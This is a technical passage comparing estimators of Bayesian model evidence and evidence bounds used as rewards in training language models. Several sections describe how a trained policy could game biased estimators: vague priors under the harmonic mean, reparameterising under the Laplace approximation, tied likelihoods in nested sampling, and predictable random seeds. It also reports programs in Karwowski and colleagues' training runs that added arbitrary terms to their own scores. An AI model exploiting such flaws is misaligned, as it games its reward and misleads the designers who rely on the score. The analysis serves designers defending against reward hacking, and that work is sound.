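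Raftery, Newton and colleagues (2007), in *Estimating the Integrated Likelihood via Posterior Simulation Using the Harmonic Mean Identity*, show the same pattern in a normal model with one data point. The running estimate drifts upwards until a draw with a very small likelihood makes it drop sharply. To stabilise the estimate, they integrate out some of the parameters exactly before averaging, which never increases the variance of the reciprocal likelihood and in this model makes it finite. In a study of flowering time in 105 plants, the ordinary harmonic mean favoured two genetic locations over three by a factor of 13.15, while the stabilised version gave a factor of 4.39.

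Another remedy, due to Gelfand and Dey, replaces 1/L with f/(L × prior), where f is any probability density. If f is uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 in the three-toss example, the average is still 12, but the relative variance is 0.584 per draw because f excludes the ends of the range, where L is close to zero. The choice of likelihood also matters for such variants. For models of US and UK inflation, *Pitfalls of Estimating the Marginal Likelihood Using the Modified Harmonic Mean* reports that a version based on the likelihood of observed and hidden variables together had substantial bias and tended to select the wrong model, while a version based on the observed data alone worked well.

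According to *Harmonic mean estimator*, a software guide from astro-informatics, the University of Toronto statistician Radford Neal immediately recognised that the original estimator could fail catastrophically. He later called it the "Worst Monte Carlo Method Ever". One reason it fails is that the evidence depends strongly on the prior, while posterior draws may hardly depend on it. Suppose a program models one measurement, 0, as an unknown mean plus normal noise of standard deviation 1. If the mean has a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation 10, the evidence is 0.040. If the prior's standard deviation is 1,000, the evidence is 0.0004. The posterior is almost the same in both cases, so a typical run of 10,000 posterior draws gives an estimate of about 0.12 with either prior. That is about 3 times the true evidence for the first prior and 300 times for the second.

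The harmonic mean is probably the easiest estimator for a policy to exploit, since the policy doesn't need lucky runs. Evidence normally penalizes a program for vague priors and unneeded parameters, but the harmonic mean removes most of that penalty. A policy trained on it would likely drift towards large, vague models that fit the data closely.

### Moving gradually from the prior to the posterior

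Annealed importance sampling, which Neal published in 2001, avoids jumping from the prior to the posterior in one step. Friel and Wyse (2011), in *Estimating the model evidence*, review it alongside the harmonic mean and nested sampling. The method uses intermediate distributions proportional to prior(u) × L(u)^β, where β (often called an inverse temperature) rises from 0 to 1. A run draws u₀ from the prior, then moves it with a Markov chain step that leaves the first intermediate distribution unchanged, then with a step for the next, and so on. Its weight is

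w = L(u₀)^(β₁−β₀) × L(u₁)^(β₂−β₁) × … × L(u_(T−1))^(β_T−β_(T−1)).

The average of w over runs is an unbiased estimate of Z for any number of steps, even if the Markov chain barely moves, though poor movement raises the variance. If the chain never moves, w equals L(u₀) and the method becomes prior averaging. In the three-toss example, adding one intermediate distribution at β = 1/2 with perfect moves lowers the relative variance from 0.371 for prior averaging to 0.247. Because the exponents sum to one, no weight can exceed the highest likelihood, so the variance is finite whenever the likelihood has a maximum.

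In hard problems, most single runs underestimate the evidence, for the same reason as in importance sampling. The hard problems are models with several separate peaks, because a run that settles on the wrong peak early cannot easily move to another. A policy could add a tall, narrow peak that few runs find, but this again would help the policy only under selection.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the same path to a whole population. At each temperature the code

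1. weights every particle (a current guess at u) by L(u) raised to the increase in β,
2. multiplies the running estimate of Z by the average weight,
3. resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, and
4. moves each one with a Markov chain step.

If the temperatures are fixed in advance, the final product is unbiased for Z with any number of particles.

But much software chooses the temperatures during the run. PyMC, the language in which Karwowski and colleagues' policy wrote its programs, includes a sampler that does this by default. It raises β until the current particles' weights become too unequal. The same particles then determine both the temperature and the average weight, so the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

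A calculation with two particles shows the effect. Suppose the unknown quantity has two possible values, with likelihoods 0.16 and 0.01. If both particles have the same likelihood, the code goes straight to β = 1. If they differ, it stops at β = 1/2, draws two fresh particles from the exact intermediate distribution, and then continues to β = 1. When the value with likelihood 0.16 has a prior probability of 0.1, the evidence is 0.025 but the estimate averages 0.0184, which is 27 per cent too low. When that prior probability is 0.9, the evidence is 0.145 and the estimate averages 0.1473, which is 1.6 per cent too high. The average would equal the evidence if the code always went straight to β = 1, or if it always stopped at β = 1/2.

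The bias shrinks as the number of particles grows, and with hundreds of particles on an easy model it should be tiny. The code can easily remove it by running once to choose the temperatures, then freezing them and estimating Z with new particles. The same fix works for step sizes that the sampler tunes on its current particles. Without it, a policy could in principle favour models for which adaptation biases the estimate upwards.

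The log scores from the three-toss training runs can be checked without extra computation. The likelihood of coin tosses under an honest program is at most 1, so every factor in the sequential Monte Carlo product is at most 1 and the log score cannot be positive. Karwowski and colleagues saw scores of +7 to +20 nats, which sampling noise cannot explain, however few particles the sampler uses.

### Dividing by the posterior density

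Bayes' theorem also gives the evidence at any single point u*:

Z = L(u*) × prior(u*) / posterior(u*).

As Llorente and colleagues explain, one family of methods estimates the posterior density at a point u* of high probability, then divides the likelihood times the prior at u* by that estimate to get the evidence Z. The best known is Chib's method (1995), which runs a sampler that updates the parameters in blocks from known conditional distributions and averages the conditional density of u* over the sampler's output. If the draws come from the exact posterior and the density estimate is unbiased, the method is unbiased for 1/Z, so its estimate of Z is slightly too high on average. The variance can be infinite if the conditional densities are unbounded.

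Larger errors come from samplers that do not explore the whole posterior. A model that divides data into three unlabelled clusters has six equivalent posterior peaks, one for each way of numbering the clusters. If the sampler stays in one peak and u* lies there, the estimated posterior density at u* is six times too high, and the estimated log evidence is 1.79 nats too low. If u* lies at a peak that the sampler rarely visits, the estimated evidence is too high.

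Simpler estimators in this family smooth the draws to estimate the density, which flattens peaks. If the posterior is normal and the smoothing width is half its standard deviation, the estimated density at the peak is too low by a factor of 1.118 for each independent parameter. This adds 0.11 nats per parameter to the estimated log evidence, or 1.1 nats for ten parameters. A policy could raise its reward by adding parameters that do nothing.

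### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak û. For d parameters,

log Z ≈ log(L(û) × prior(û)) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log(L × prior) at the peak. Nothing in the formula is random, so the variance is zero, but the estimate isn't unbiased for anything. Weinberg (2009), in *Computing the Bayes Factor from a Markov chain Monte Carlo Simulation*, calls it stable but says that its assumptions about the posterior's shape are strong and often inappropriate.

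For the three tosses, the peak is at p = 1/3 with likelihood 4/27, and H is 13.5. The approximation gives 0.101, which is 21 per cent too high. If the program instead describes the coin by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the model and its evidence are mathematically unchanged, but the peak moves to p = 0.4 and the approximation gives 0.079, which is 5 per cent too low.

A policy could therefore gain 0.245 nats by rewriting the program in terms of p, without changing any predictions. The possible gain has no upper limit, because as the posterior becomes flat around its peak, H approaches zero and the reported evidence goes to infinity, while the true evidence stays finite. The error is the same on every run, so plain policy-gradient training would exploit it too.

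### Nested sampling

Nested sampling, which Skilling introduced in 2004, turns the integral over u into an integral over shares of the prior. It keeps N live points drawn from the prior. At each step it removes the point with the lowest likelihood, records that likelihood, and replaces the point with a new prior draw of higher likelihood. Each removal multiplies the remaining share of the prior by about e^(−1/N), so the code can assign a share to each recorded likelihood, multiply the two, and sum the products. At the end it adds the contribution of the remaining live points.

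Nested sampling with N live points gives an unbiased estimate of Z if every replacement is an exact independent draw, no likelihoods are tied, the procedure runs to the end, and the i-th recorded likelihood gets the weight (1/N)(1 − 1/N)^(i−1). These weights add up to at most one, so the variance of the estimate is finite if the likelihood has a maximum. The usual exponential weights have a small bias. The standard error of log Z is about √(KL(posterior‖prior)/N). For the program with twenty coins, 100 live points would give an error of about 0.66 nats, whereas prior averaging would need 10¹⁹ draws.

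The weak point of nested sampling is the step that replaces discarded live points, which usually relies on short Markov chains. If no live points remain near one of the likelihood's peaks, the evidence estimate is too low. If the chains stay too close to points of high likelihood, the recorded likelihoods rise faster than the prior share shrinks, and the estimate is too high.

Tied likelihoods cause a more exploitable error. A fair-coin program can draw one of the eight possible sequences of three tosses at random and check whether it matches the data. The likelihood is 1 for the matching sequence and 0 for the others, so the evidence is 1/8. About seven eighths of the live points start with zero likelihood. The code removes them one by one and assumes that the remaining share of the prior shrinks each time, so it estimates that share as e^(−7/8), or 0.417, instead of 1/8. This makes the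 program's log score 1.20 nats too high for every data set. Code that breaks ties at random avoids the error. With code that doesn't, a policy could raise its score by writing programs that draw possible data at random and check for an exact match.

### Nineteen methods on evolutionary trees

In *19 dubious ways to compute the marginal likelihood of a phylogenetic tree*, Fourment, Magee and colleagues (2018) compared nineteen estimators on five real sets of DNA sequences, with 25 to 50 species each. They estimated the evidence for every plausible evolutionary tree (for the largest set, the 1,000 most probable ones). They then converted the estimates into probabilities for groupings of species and compared these with the probabilities from very long reference runs. They called a typical error below 0.01 good and one above 0.05 poor.

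Averaging over the prior was the least accurate of the nineteen methods. The harmonic mean was "a very bad estimator", and nested sampling was slow and poor. Generalised stepping-stone sampling, which moves gradually from a reference distribution to the posterior, was the most accurate but also among the slowest. Run times ranged from under a second to over 10,000 seconds per tree.

Some fast methods performed about as well as much slower ones. Fourment and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each branch length, in the manner of the Laplace approximation, and used the result as the proposal for importance sampling. With 10,000 draws, this method was about as accurate as the best one and a thousand times faster. Bridge sampling, the subject of the tutorial by Gronau and colleagues, matched the ordinary stepping-stone methods in about a tenth of the time. Even a crude substitute for the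 evidence, the highest value of likelihood times prior, outperformed six of the nineteen methods.

Their measure ignores any error that is the same for all trees, because such an error cancels when the estimates are converted to probabilities. That makes the ranking more relevant to GRPO, where a constant error in the log evidence also cancels. The methods were less accurate on improbable trees than on probable ones, so their errors depended on the tree being scored. Methods whose results varied more between repeated runs were generally less accurate, so repeating runs is an easy first test for the random methods.

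But no policy had written these trees to raise an estimate. The Laplace-type methods did well on branch lengths that shared one fixed parameterisation, but a policy that writes programs can choose its own parameterisation. For training, sequential Monte Carlo or annealed importance sampling with fixed temperatures seems a safer default, because their estimates are correct on average however the policy writes the model. This holds only if the moves are valid and the code does not take the logarithm of a very noisy estimate.

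| Estimator | Unbiased for | Usual error in the evidence | Variance is infinite when | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior average | Z | Too low with few draws | The squared likelihood has an infinite prior average | More data, more parameters, vague priors |
| Importance sampling | Z | Too low with few draws | The proposal's tails are too thin | Posterior wider than the proposal; hidden peaks |
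| Harmonic mean | 1/Z | Too high | 1/L has an infinite prior average | Vague priors, unneeded parameters |
| Annealed importance sampling | Z | Too low in hard problems | Possible only if the likelihood has no maximum | Separate peaks, few temperatures |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Z with fixed temperatures; nothing exactly with adaptive ones | Too low in hard problems; adaptation can push either way | Possible only if the likelihood has no maximum | Separate peaks, few particles |
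| Chib's method | 1/Z, with exact posterior draws | Too low if the sampler misses equivalent peaks; too high if it rarely visits u* | Possible if conditional densities have no upper limit | Interchangeable clusters, slow samplers |
| Laplace approximation | Nothing | Either direction, the same on every run | Never | Skewed or flat-topped posteriors, choice of parameterisation |
| Nested sampling | Z, with suitable weights, exact draws and no ties | Too low if it loses a peak; too high with unbroken ties | Possible only if the likelihood has no maximum | Tied likelihoods, separate peaks |

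## Match the direction of a bound to the direction of optimisation

Estimators that average to Z, such as sequential Monte Carlo with fixed temperatures, give a log evidence that is too low on average. A policy can exploit this error, as the program that fixes p at 0.07 showed. But the direction of the error limits how much the policy can gain when training raises the score, though it gives no protection when training lowers the score.

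### Two lower bounds from Jensen's inequality

The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. If we apply it to the importance weights w(u) of the last section, which average to Z over draws from the proposal q, we get

E[log w(u)] ≤ log E[w(u)] = log Z.

The left-hand side is the ELBO. By Bayes' theorem, w(u) equals Z × posterior(u) / q(u), so the gap between the two sides is KL(q‖posterior), which is zero only if the proposal q is the posterior.

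For the three tosses, with the prior as proposal, the ELBO is the average of log p + 2 log(1 − p). Each logarithm averages −1, so the ELBO is −3 and the gap is 0.515 nats, as seen earlier for single-draw estimates. The narrower proposal from the last section, 504p³(1 − p)⁵, has an ELBO of −2.594 and a gap of only 0.109 nats, even though its weights have infinite variance. A tight ELBO is therefore not evidence that the weights have finite variance.

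The importance-weighted bound averages K weights before taking the logarithm:

E[log((w₁ + … + w_K)/K)] ≤ log Z.

The bound never gets looser as K grows. The average of K + 1 weights equals the average of their K + 1 leave-one-out averages, so Jensen's inequality puts the bound for K + 1 at or above the bound for K. When the weights have a finite relative variance v, the bound is about v/(2K) below the true value for large K.

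The argument requires only that the estimate be positive and average to Z, so it also applies to annealed importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) calls the log estimates from these methods stochastic lower bounds, although the estimate from a single run can exceed log Z.

### What the gap can cost

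Suppose we choose the model with the highest exact lower bound. Write the bound for model m as ℓ(m) = log Z(m) − g(m), where the gap g(m) is never negative. Then

log Z(chosen) ≥ ℓ(chosen) ≥ ℓ(best) = log Z(best) − g(best).

So the chosen model's log evidence falls short of the best model's by at most the best model's gap. For example, suppose model A has log evidence −100 and a gap of 8, and model B has log evidence −103 and a gap of 1. Their bounds are −108 and −104, so we choose B and lose 3 nats, when the most we could have lost is 8. Because this maximum depends only on the best model's gap, the policy cannot increase it by writing other programs with unusual gaps.

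The loss can come close to the limit. A program that fixes the chance of heads at 0.056 has log evidence −2.998 for the three tosses. This is just above the uniform program's bound of −3, so choosing it loses 0.513 nats.

The choice favours models whose posterior is close to the proposal. With a hundred heads in three hundred tosses, the uniform program has log evidence −193.6 and the fair-coin program −207.9. But with the prior as proposal, the uniform program's ELBO is −300, so the fair coin is chosen and we lose 14 nats of log evidence. The guarantee still holds, but it is nearly useless because the gap between the best model's log evidence and its ELBO is 106 nats. Averaging 500 draws inside the logarithm shrinks that gap to about 0.01 nats.

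A training run may also stop before it reaches the maximum, and the evidence can fall along the way while the bound rises. But the evidence is always at least as high as the exact bound.

If we choose by an upper bound instead, the shortfall is at most the *chosen* model's gap. The policy can enlarge that gap by writing models with loose upper bounds, so this limit offers little protection.

### How far a lucky estimate can rise

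Training code usually sees single noisy runs and not the exact bound. Let Ẑ be an estimate that is never negative and averages to Z. Markov's inequality says that Ẑ can be c or more times its average with probability at most 1/c, since otherwise those values alone would push the average above Z. Setting c = e^b gives

P(log Ẑ ≥ log Z + b) ≤ e^(−b).

The probability of overshooting by 3 nats is at most 5 per cent, and the probability of overshooting by 7 nats is less than 0.1 per cent.

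Now suppose the code scores N candidates and keeps the highest. Each ratio rᵢ = Ẑᵢ/Zᵢ averages one, and the largest ratio is at most their sum, so

E[max log rᵢ] ≤ log E[max rᵢ] ≤ log E[r₁ + … + r_N] = log N.

The winner's expected overshoot is therefore at most log N, even if the variance is infinite. The estimates need not be independent, and the policy may choose each program after seeing earlier scores, as long as every estimate uses fresh randomness. The limit is 6.7 nats for a batch of 800 programs and 13.6 nats if selection runs over 800,000 estimates during training.

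The last section's program with a hidden value comes fairly close. The best of 800 copies overshoots by about 4.5 nats on average.

When Ẑ is unbiased for Z, more noise helps the policy only up to a point. If the errors in log Ẑ are normal with standard deviation σ, log Ẑ must be σ²/2 too low on average for Ẑ to average to Z. The largest of 800 normal errors is about 3.2σ above their mean, so the largest overshoot averages about 3.2σ − σ²/2. This peaks at roughly 5 nats when σ is 3.2 and falls back to zero when σ is 6.4. If the estimator is instead unbiased for log Z, there is no σ²/2 term, and the overshoot keeps growing with σ.

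Together, the two guarantees imply that when the code selects on noisy log estimates, the chosen model's expected shortfall is at most log N plus the best model's average gap. This bound is weak if programs differ by a fraction of a nat, so reducing variance is still worthwhile. With 500 prior draws, the highest-scoring of 800 copies of the uniform program overshoots by only about 0.09 nats.

The log N limit holds only if the sampler draws from the stated distributions and weights the draws correctly. Small violations change the limit only slightly. If the average estimate is 1.6 per cent too high, as in the example of adaptive temperatures, the limit rises by 0.016 nats.

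A predictable random seed is much worse. Suppose the policy has learned the first number the generator will return. It can write a program that draws u between 0 and 1 and produces the observed tosses only if u falls within a window of width one millionth around that number. The evidence is 10⁻⁶, but a single-draw estimate is 1, so one candidate is enough to overshoot the log evidence by 13.8 nats.

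The guarantee also requires the code to compute the score correctly. It did not cover Karwowski and colleagues' programs that added arbitrary terms to their own scores, because the sampler was no longer estimating a probability of the data.

### Estimators that average to 1/Z

The harmonic mean has the opposite guarantee. Its average of reciprocal likelihoods, Â, is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, so Markov's inequality limits how far  can rise above 1/Z, and therefore how far the reported evidence, 1/Â, can fall *below* Z. The bias from Jensen's inequality also reverses, so the reported log evidence is too high on average. With one posterior draw for the three tosses, it averages −2.25, which is 0.235 nats above the true value. Nothing limits the overshoot, and training a policy to maximise the score favours outputs where the overshoot is large.

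An estimate that errs upwards is still useful as a check. Grosse and colleagues run annealed importance sampling or sequential Monte Carlo forwards to get a stochastic lower bound, then backwards from an exact posterior draw to get a stochastic upper bound. The lower bound is more than b nats too high with probability at most e^(−b), and the same limit applies to the upper bound being more than b nats too low. So if the two bounds are close, both are probably close to the true value.

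Exact posterior draws are rarely available for real data, but we can get one by simulating the data. If we draw u from the prior and then generate data from u, that u is an exact draw from the posterior given those data. Designers could use such draws to measure the gap on data simulated from a policy's programs, although the gap on the real data may differ.

### Pushing a lower bound down

A policy-gradient update lowers the log-probability log π(y) of every answer y with a negative advantage. An ordinary language model writes its tokens in order, so the code can compute log π(y) exactly. A masked diffusion language model starts from a fully masked text and fills in tokens over many steps, in varying order. The probability of the finished text is an average over all the orders in which the model could have filled it in. This average is an evidence, with the order as the unknown quantity,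 and it takes too much computation to evaluate.

Many training methods therefore replace log π(y) with an ELBO. The code masks a random fraction t of the tokens, adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to the masked tokens, and divides by t. Even when the reward is exact, estimation error enters through the policy's probabilities.

Pushing down the ELBO of a text can raise the text's true probability. Suppose a model fills in a two-token text, is equally likely to start with either token, and produces AA with probability 0.25 in either order. The log-probability and the ELBO are then both −1.386. Training that penalises AA by pushing its ELBO down might change its probability to 0.001 × 0.5 when the left token comes first and 0.9 × 0.9 when the right token does. The ELBO, which averages the logarithms of these two probabilities, falls to −3.906, but the true probability, which averages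 the probabilities themselves, rises from 0.25 to 0.405.

The optimiser has lowered the bound by widening the gap, which can grow without limit. If one order becomes impossible, the ELBO is minus infinity, no matter how probable the text remains. Minimising a lower bound has also made training diverge in practice.

### The sandwiched policy gradient

Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, use a different bound for each direction. For an answer with advantage A, their objective contains

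- A × (lower bound on log π) if A is positive or zero, and
- A × (upper bound on log π) if A is negative.

Both products are at most A × log π, so the whole objective is a lower bound on the one the designers want to maximise.

The upper bound also follows from Jensen's inequality. For any β ≥ 1, the power w^β curves upwards, so (E[w])^β ≤ E[w^β], and hence

log Z ≤ (1/β) log E[w^β].

To make this computable, Wang and colleagues derive a version that handles each token separately, plus a constant. They drop the constant because it doesn't depend on the model's parameters and so doesn't affect the gradient.

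The constant does matter for the guarantee. In the two-token example with β = 1, the version without the constant gives AA a probability of 0.315, below the true 0.405, so it is not an upper bound. Adding the constant makes it an upper bound, but a nearly uninformative one. For two tokens and 128 equally spaced masking steps, the constant is 19.4 nats, which puts the bound on the log-probability at about +18, even though log-probabilities cannot exceed zero. The constant vanishes if β is at least the number of tokens, but Wang and colleagues generated 256 tokens and used β between 1 and 2 in their main runs.

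The way the method's gradient weights the orders is therefore a stronger argument for it than the size of the bound. The left token in the example has probability 0.9 in one order and 0.001 in the other. The ELBO's derivative is 0.56 with respect to the larger probability and 500 with respect to the smaller, so minimising it mostly pushes down a probability that is already tiny. With β = 2, the upper bound's derivatives are 1.1 and 0.001, so minimising it mostly lowers the probability in the order that still produces the text.

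Estimating the upper bound adds another bias. The logarithm is outside the average, so an estimate from a few masked copies of the text is too low on average. Wang and colleagues used two copies. In the two-token example, if each copy gives one of a token's two probabilities at random, the two-copy estimate averages exactly halfway between the lower bound and the intended upper one. Wang and colleagues also tried a looser upper bound that sampling can estimate without bias. With β = 1, it scored 57.9 per cent on Countdown, a task of reaching a target number by arithmetic, against 66.4 for the tighter bound.

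In their main experiments, they penalise bad answers with a fixed, equal mixture of the two bounds. They prove that, for each parameter, some mixture has a lower gradient variance than either bound alone, apart from degenerate cases. The best weight differs between parameters and need not lie between 0 and 1.

They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model, on mathematics problems, Countdown and four-by-four Sudoku. With answers of up to 256 tokens, the mixture scored 86.1 per cent on GSM8K, against 82.5 for the best earlier method. On MATH500, a harder mathematics test, it scored 40.0 against 37.4. The gains were larger on Countdown (70.7 against 52.3) and Sudoku (94.0 against 67.0).

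Most of that improvement doesn't come from the choice of bound. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three answer lengths, when only the treatment of penalised answers changes.

| Log-probability used for penalised answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (penalised answers ignored) | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower bound | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
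| Half of each | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Replacing the lower bound with the mixture gained between 1.0 and 7.6 points. On Sudoku, performance with the lower bound rose quickly and then levelled off. Performance with the upper bound ended higher, but training was slower and less stable. Even using the wrong bound was much better than ignoring bad answers.

Two other changes mattered more on Countdown. Masking the text in blocks, to match how the model generates it, raised the mixture's accuracy from 62.8 to 69.9 per cent. Estimating the bounds from four masked copies instead of two then raised it to 81.8 per cent, though accuracy on MATH500 fell from 38.4 to 37.6 per cent. Designers with spare compute should probably try more masked copies before a new bound.

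The reverse mismatch also did harm. When Wang and colleagues used upper bounds for both rewarded and penalised answers, Countdown accuracy fell from 69.3 to 48.5 per cent, though MATH500 accuracy barely changed. Accuracy also depended on β. With the upper bound alone, Sudoku accuracy was 86.1 per cent at β = 1 and 29.3 per cent at β = 2. At β = 0.5, where the formula is not an upper bound even in theory, Sudoku accuracy was 58.5 per cent, but Countdown accuracy reached 71.5 per cent, higher than at any valid β they tried.

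Of the checkpoints taken every hundred steps, these scores come from the one that did best on the test questions, and choosing it that way is itself selection on noisy estimates. When Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints on half the questions and tested on the rest, the mixture's scores were up to 1.9 points lower, though it still beat every earlier method. The smaller differences in the table may be luck, but the 7.6-point difference on Sudoku is harder to explain that way.

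Adding a constant to all rewards until none is negative avoids the need for an upper bound, but it also changes what the model is trained to do. With exact log-probabilities, the constant would act as a baseline and leave the average gradient unchanged. The average gradient of an ELBO is not zero, so the constant also rewards the model for shrinking the gap on its own outputs. In the experiments, shifted rewards gave 25.4 or 31.6 per cent on Countdown, depending on the training algorithm.

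Other groups still use the ELBO in both directions, with mixed results. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that simply replacing the whole text's log-probability with the ELBO was "practically unusable". A stabilised version learned faster and reached a higher reward than three alternatives. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) describes an ELBO-based method for large-scale training. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training with ELBO-based estimates reached a score of 0.95 on GenEval, an image-generation benchmark, with up to 4.68 times fewer training prompts than a method that follows the whole generation path. The choice of policy-gradient loss made little difference. However, *GDSD* (2026) warns that the ELBO's bias can make training collapse.

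Another approach avoids using the probability of the whole text by treating each filling-in step as an action with its own gradient. Wang and colleagues tried this and got 46.1 per cent on Countdown. Their updates on MATH500 took 7.5 minutes instead of 0.6. Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, reduce the computation by updating on only some steps, chosen according to the model's uncertainty.

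### Evidence bounds as rewards for reasoning

A language model that reasons before it answers also defines an evidence. Let c be the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes first, and let a* be the reference answer to question x. The probability that the model gives a* is the average of π(a* | x, c) over the chains it might write. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use a lower bound on its logarithm as the training objective:

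E[log π(a* | x, c)] ≤ log π(a* | x).

The reward for each chain is the log-probability of the reference answer after it, and a second term trains the model to give that answer. The method doesn't need a program to check answers, so it also works for proofs.

The gap is the KL divergence from the model's chains to its posterior over chains given the right answer. It is zero only if every chain makes the answer equally probable, so the bound penalises a model whose reasoning succeeds only some of the time. For example, one model might give the right answer with probability 0.9 after half of its chains and 0.001 after the other half, while another gives it with probability 0.05 after every chain. The first is right 45 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent, yet the second has the higher bound, at −3.00 compared with −3.51.

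Averaging over several chains before taking the logarithm corrects this. With four chains, the first model's bound is −1.21 and the second's is still −3.00. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern when training on the MATH dataset. The four-chain bound clearly outperformed the one-chain bound, though both used four chains per update, and it correlated better with the rate of correct answers. On test questions, it did about as well as reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, and using more chains, up to eight, helped further.

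These experiments measure the gap only through its effect on performance. On questions whose answers are hard to check, the method improved the log-probability of the reference answers, while reinforcement learning with a checker didn't. But Tang and colleagues estimated that log-probability with a four-chain bound, so part of the improvement could come from a smaller gap.

A model can also close the gap by memorising the answer, so the chain no longer matters. The bound is then exact and the training score is high, but the reasoning is useless on new questions. Tang and colleagues suspect that their second term encourages this for short answers, where a small weight on it worked best. For long proofs they needed a large weight.

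*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tightens the bound with a better proposal, a second model q that is given a correct answer as a hint and generates chains that lead to it. Each chain's importance weight is the probability that the original model generates the chain and then answers correctly, divided by the probability that q generates the chain. The gap of the single-chain bound is KL(q‖posterior), and averaging over K chains reduces it further.

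The weights are hard to use because a chain can have thousands of tokens, which makes the ratio of its two probabilities vary enormously. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the ratio with its geometric mean per token, which lowers the variance but adds bias. Suppose each of a chain's 1,000 tokens is 1 per cent less likely under the original model than under q. The true ratio is 0.00004 but the geometric mean is 0.99, so a chain that should have almost no weight keeps nearly full weight. With these weights, the training objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

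The bias matters most if q copies the hint into its reasoning. Such a chain reliably leads to the right answer, but the original model would be very unlikely to write it without the hint, so the true ratio would usually be small enough to rule it out. The geometric mean penalises it much less. Zhou and colleagues noticed the risk of leaked answers and trained q on chains sampled from the original model, weighted by how often they led to a correct answer. This removes the direct reward for leaking but doesn't correct the weights.

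When many expressions are correct, there are two ways to estimate how often a chain leads to a correct answer. The first is to sample answers and count the correct ones, which has variance P(1 − P) per sample, where P is the true rate. The second is to pick one of the M correct expressions at random and multiply its probability by M, which can have variance as high as (M − 1)P². With ten correct expressions and P = 0.5, the first variance is 0.25 and the second can reach 2.25. In a small training run, a model trained with the first method averaged 45.4 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.0 per cent for the second.

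In the main runs, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 55.7 per cent on the same benchmarks, compared with 51.4 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Without the hint it reached 48.2. For each question, the main runs kept the original example and only the highest-weighted of eight chains written by q. This selection relies on a biased estimate that favours long chains whose true weight is small. The accuracy gains suggest that the selection did little harm on these tasks, but they don't show how tight the bound was.

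## Decide whether to remove the bias

When K draws are averaged inside the logarithm, the log estimate is on average about v/(2K) nats too low, where v is the relative variance of one draw. The random error of a single estimate is usually much larger, about √(v/K). Training averages over a batch of B outputs, which shrinks the random error but not the bias, so the bias is larger once B exceeds 4K/v. For the uniform program in the three-toss example, that threshold is about 130 outputs with twelve draws each, or 5,400 outputs with 500 draws each.

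Several methods reduce or remove the bias, but they usually add variance. The log N limit on overshoot also no longer applies, because it holds only if the exponential of the estimate averages to Z.

### Stopping a series at random

Let L_k be the logarithm of the average of the first k importance weights. Its mean rises towards log Z as k grows, so

log Z = E[L₁] + E[L₂ − L₁] + E[L₃ − L₂] + …

Russian roulette, a technique that physicists used in early simulations of particle transport, estimates such a series without computing all of it. The code stops after a random number of terms, M, and divides each term it computes by the probability of getting that far. If one run in ten reaches a term, the term counts tenfold in that run, and its average contribution is correct. SUMO, the estimator of Luo and colleagues, applies this to log evidence:

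SUMO = L₁ + Σ (L_(k+1) − L_k) / P(M ≥ k), summed from k = 1 to M.

For example, let P(M ≥ k) = 1/k, and suppose the first three draws for the uniform program are p = 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The likelihoods are 0.147, 0.032 and 0.125, so L₁, L₂ and L₃ are −1.917, −2.414 and −2.289. Half of all runs stop at M = 1, and with these draws they return −2.414. A run that stops at M = 2 counts the second difference, L₃ − L₂, twice and returns −2.165.

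The formula fails if L₁ has no finite average. This happens with the two-headed-coin program because its first draw can have zero likelihood, and later corrections cannot fix this.

### Finite variance or finite cost

Adding one draw to an average of k draws changes the average by an amount of order 1/k, so the squared change shrinks like 1/k². Dividing by P(M ≥ k) makes that term's contribution to the variance about 1/(k² P(M ≥ k)). If P(M ≥ k) falls like k^(−s), the variance is finite only if s is below 1. But the expected number of terms is the sum of k^(−s), which is finite only if s is above 1. Luo and colleagues therefore could not guarantee that the variance and the expected number of terms would both be finite.

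They chose to keep the expected computation finite. Under their stopping rule, the probability of reaching term k is 1/k up to k = 80 and then falls by 10 per cent with each further term, which gives about five terms on average. The multipliers therefore grow exponentially after term 80. On a small Gaussian problem, the squared differences fell somewhat faster than 1/k², but still only as a power of k, which is too slow to keep the variance finite. *Bias-Free Scalable Gaussian Processes via Randomized Truncations* (2021) also warns about stopping rules with thin tails.

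This is dangerous under selection. Consider 800,000 SUMO estimates for the earlier program, whose posterior puts half its probability on one of 100,000 values. In about three of them, that value would turn up at a term with a multiplier of 60 or more, and the estimate would overshoot by over 400 nats. By comparison, when the estimate is unbiased for Z, the log N limit caps the average overshoot at 13.6 nats.

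Multilevel Monte Carlo avoids the conflict between compute and variance. Goda and Ishikawa (2019) use it to build an unbiased estimator in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of log marginal likelihood*. In its usual form, the method doubles the number of draws at each level and compares the log of the full average with the mean of the logs of its two half-averages. The largest errors cancel, so with n draws the squared difference is of order 1/n², even though a level adds n draws rather than one. If the code picks each level with probability proportional to n^(−1.5), the expected compute and the variance are both finite.

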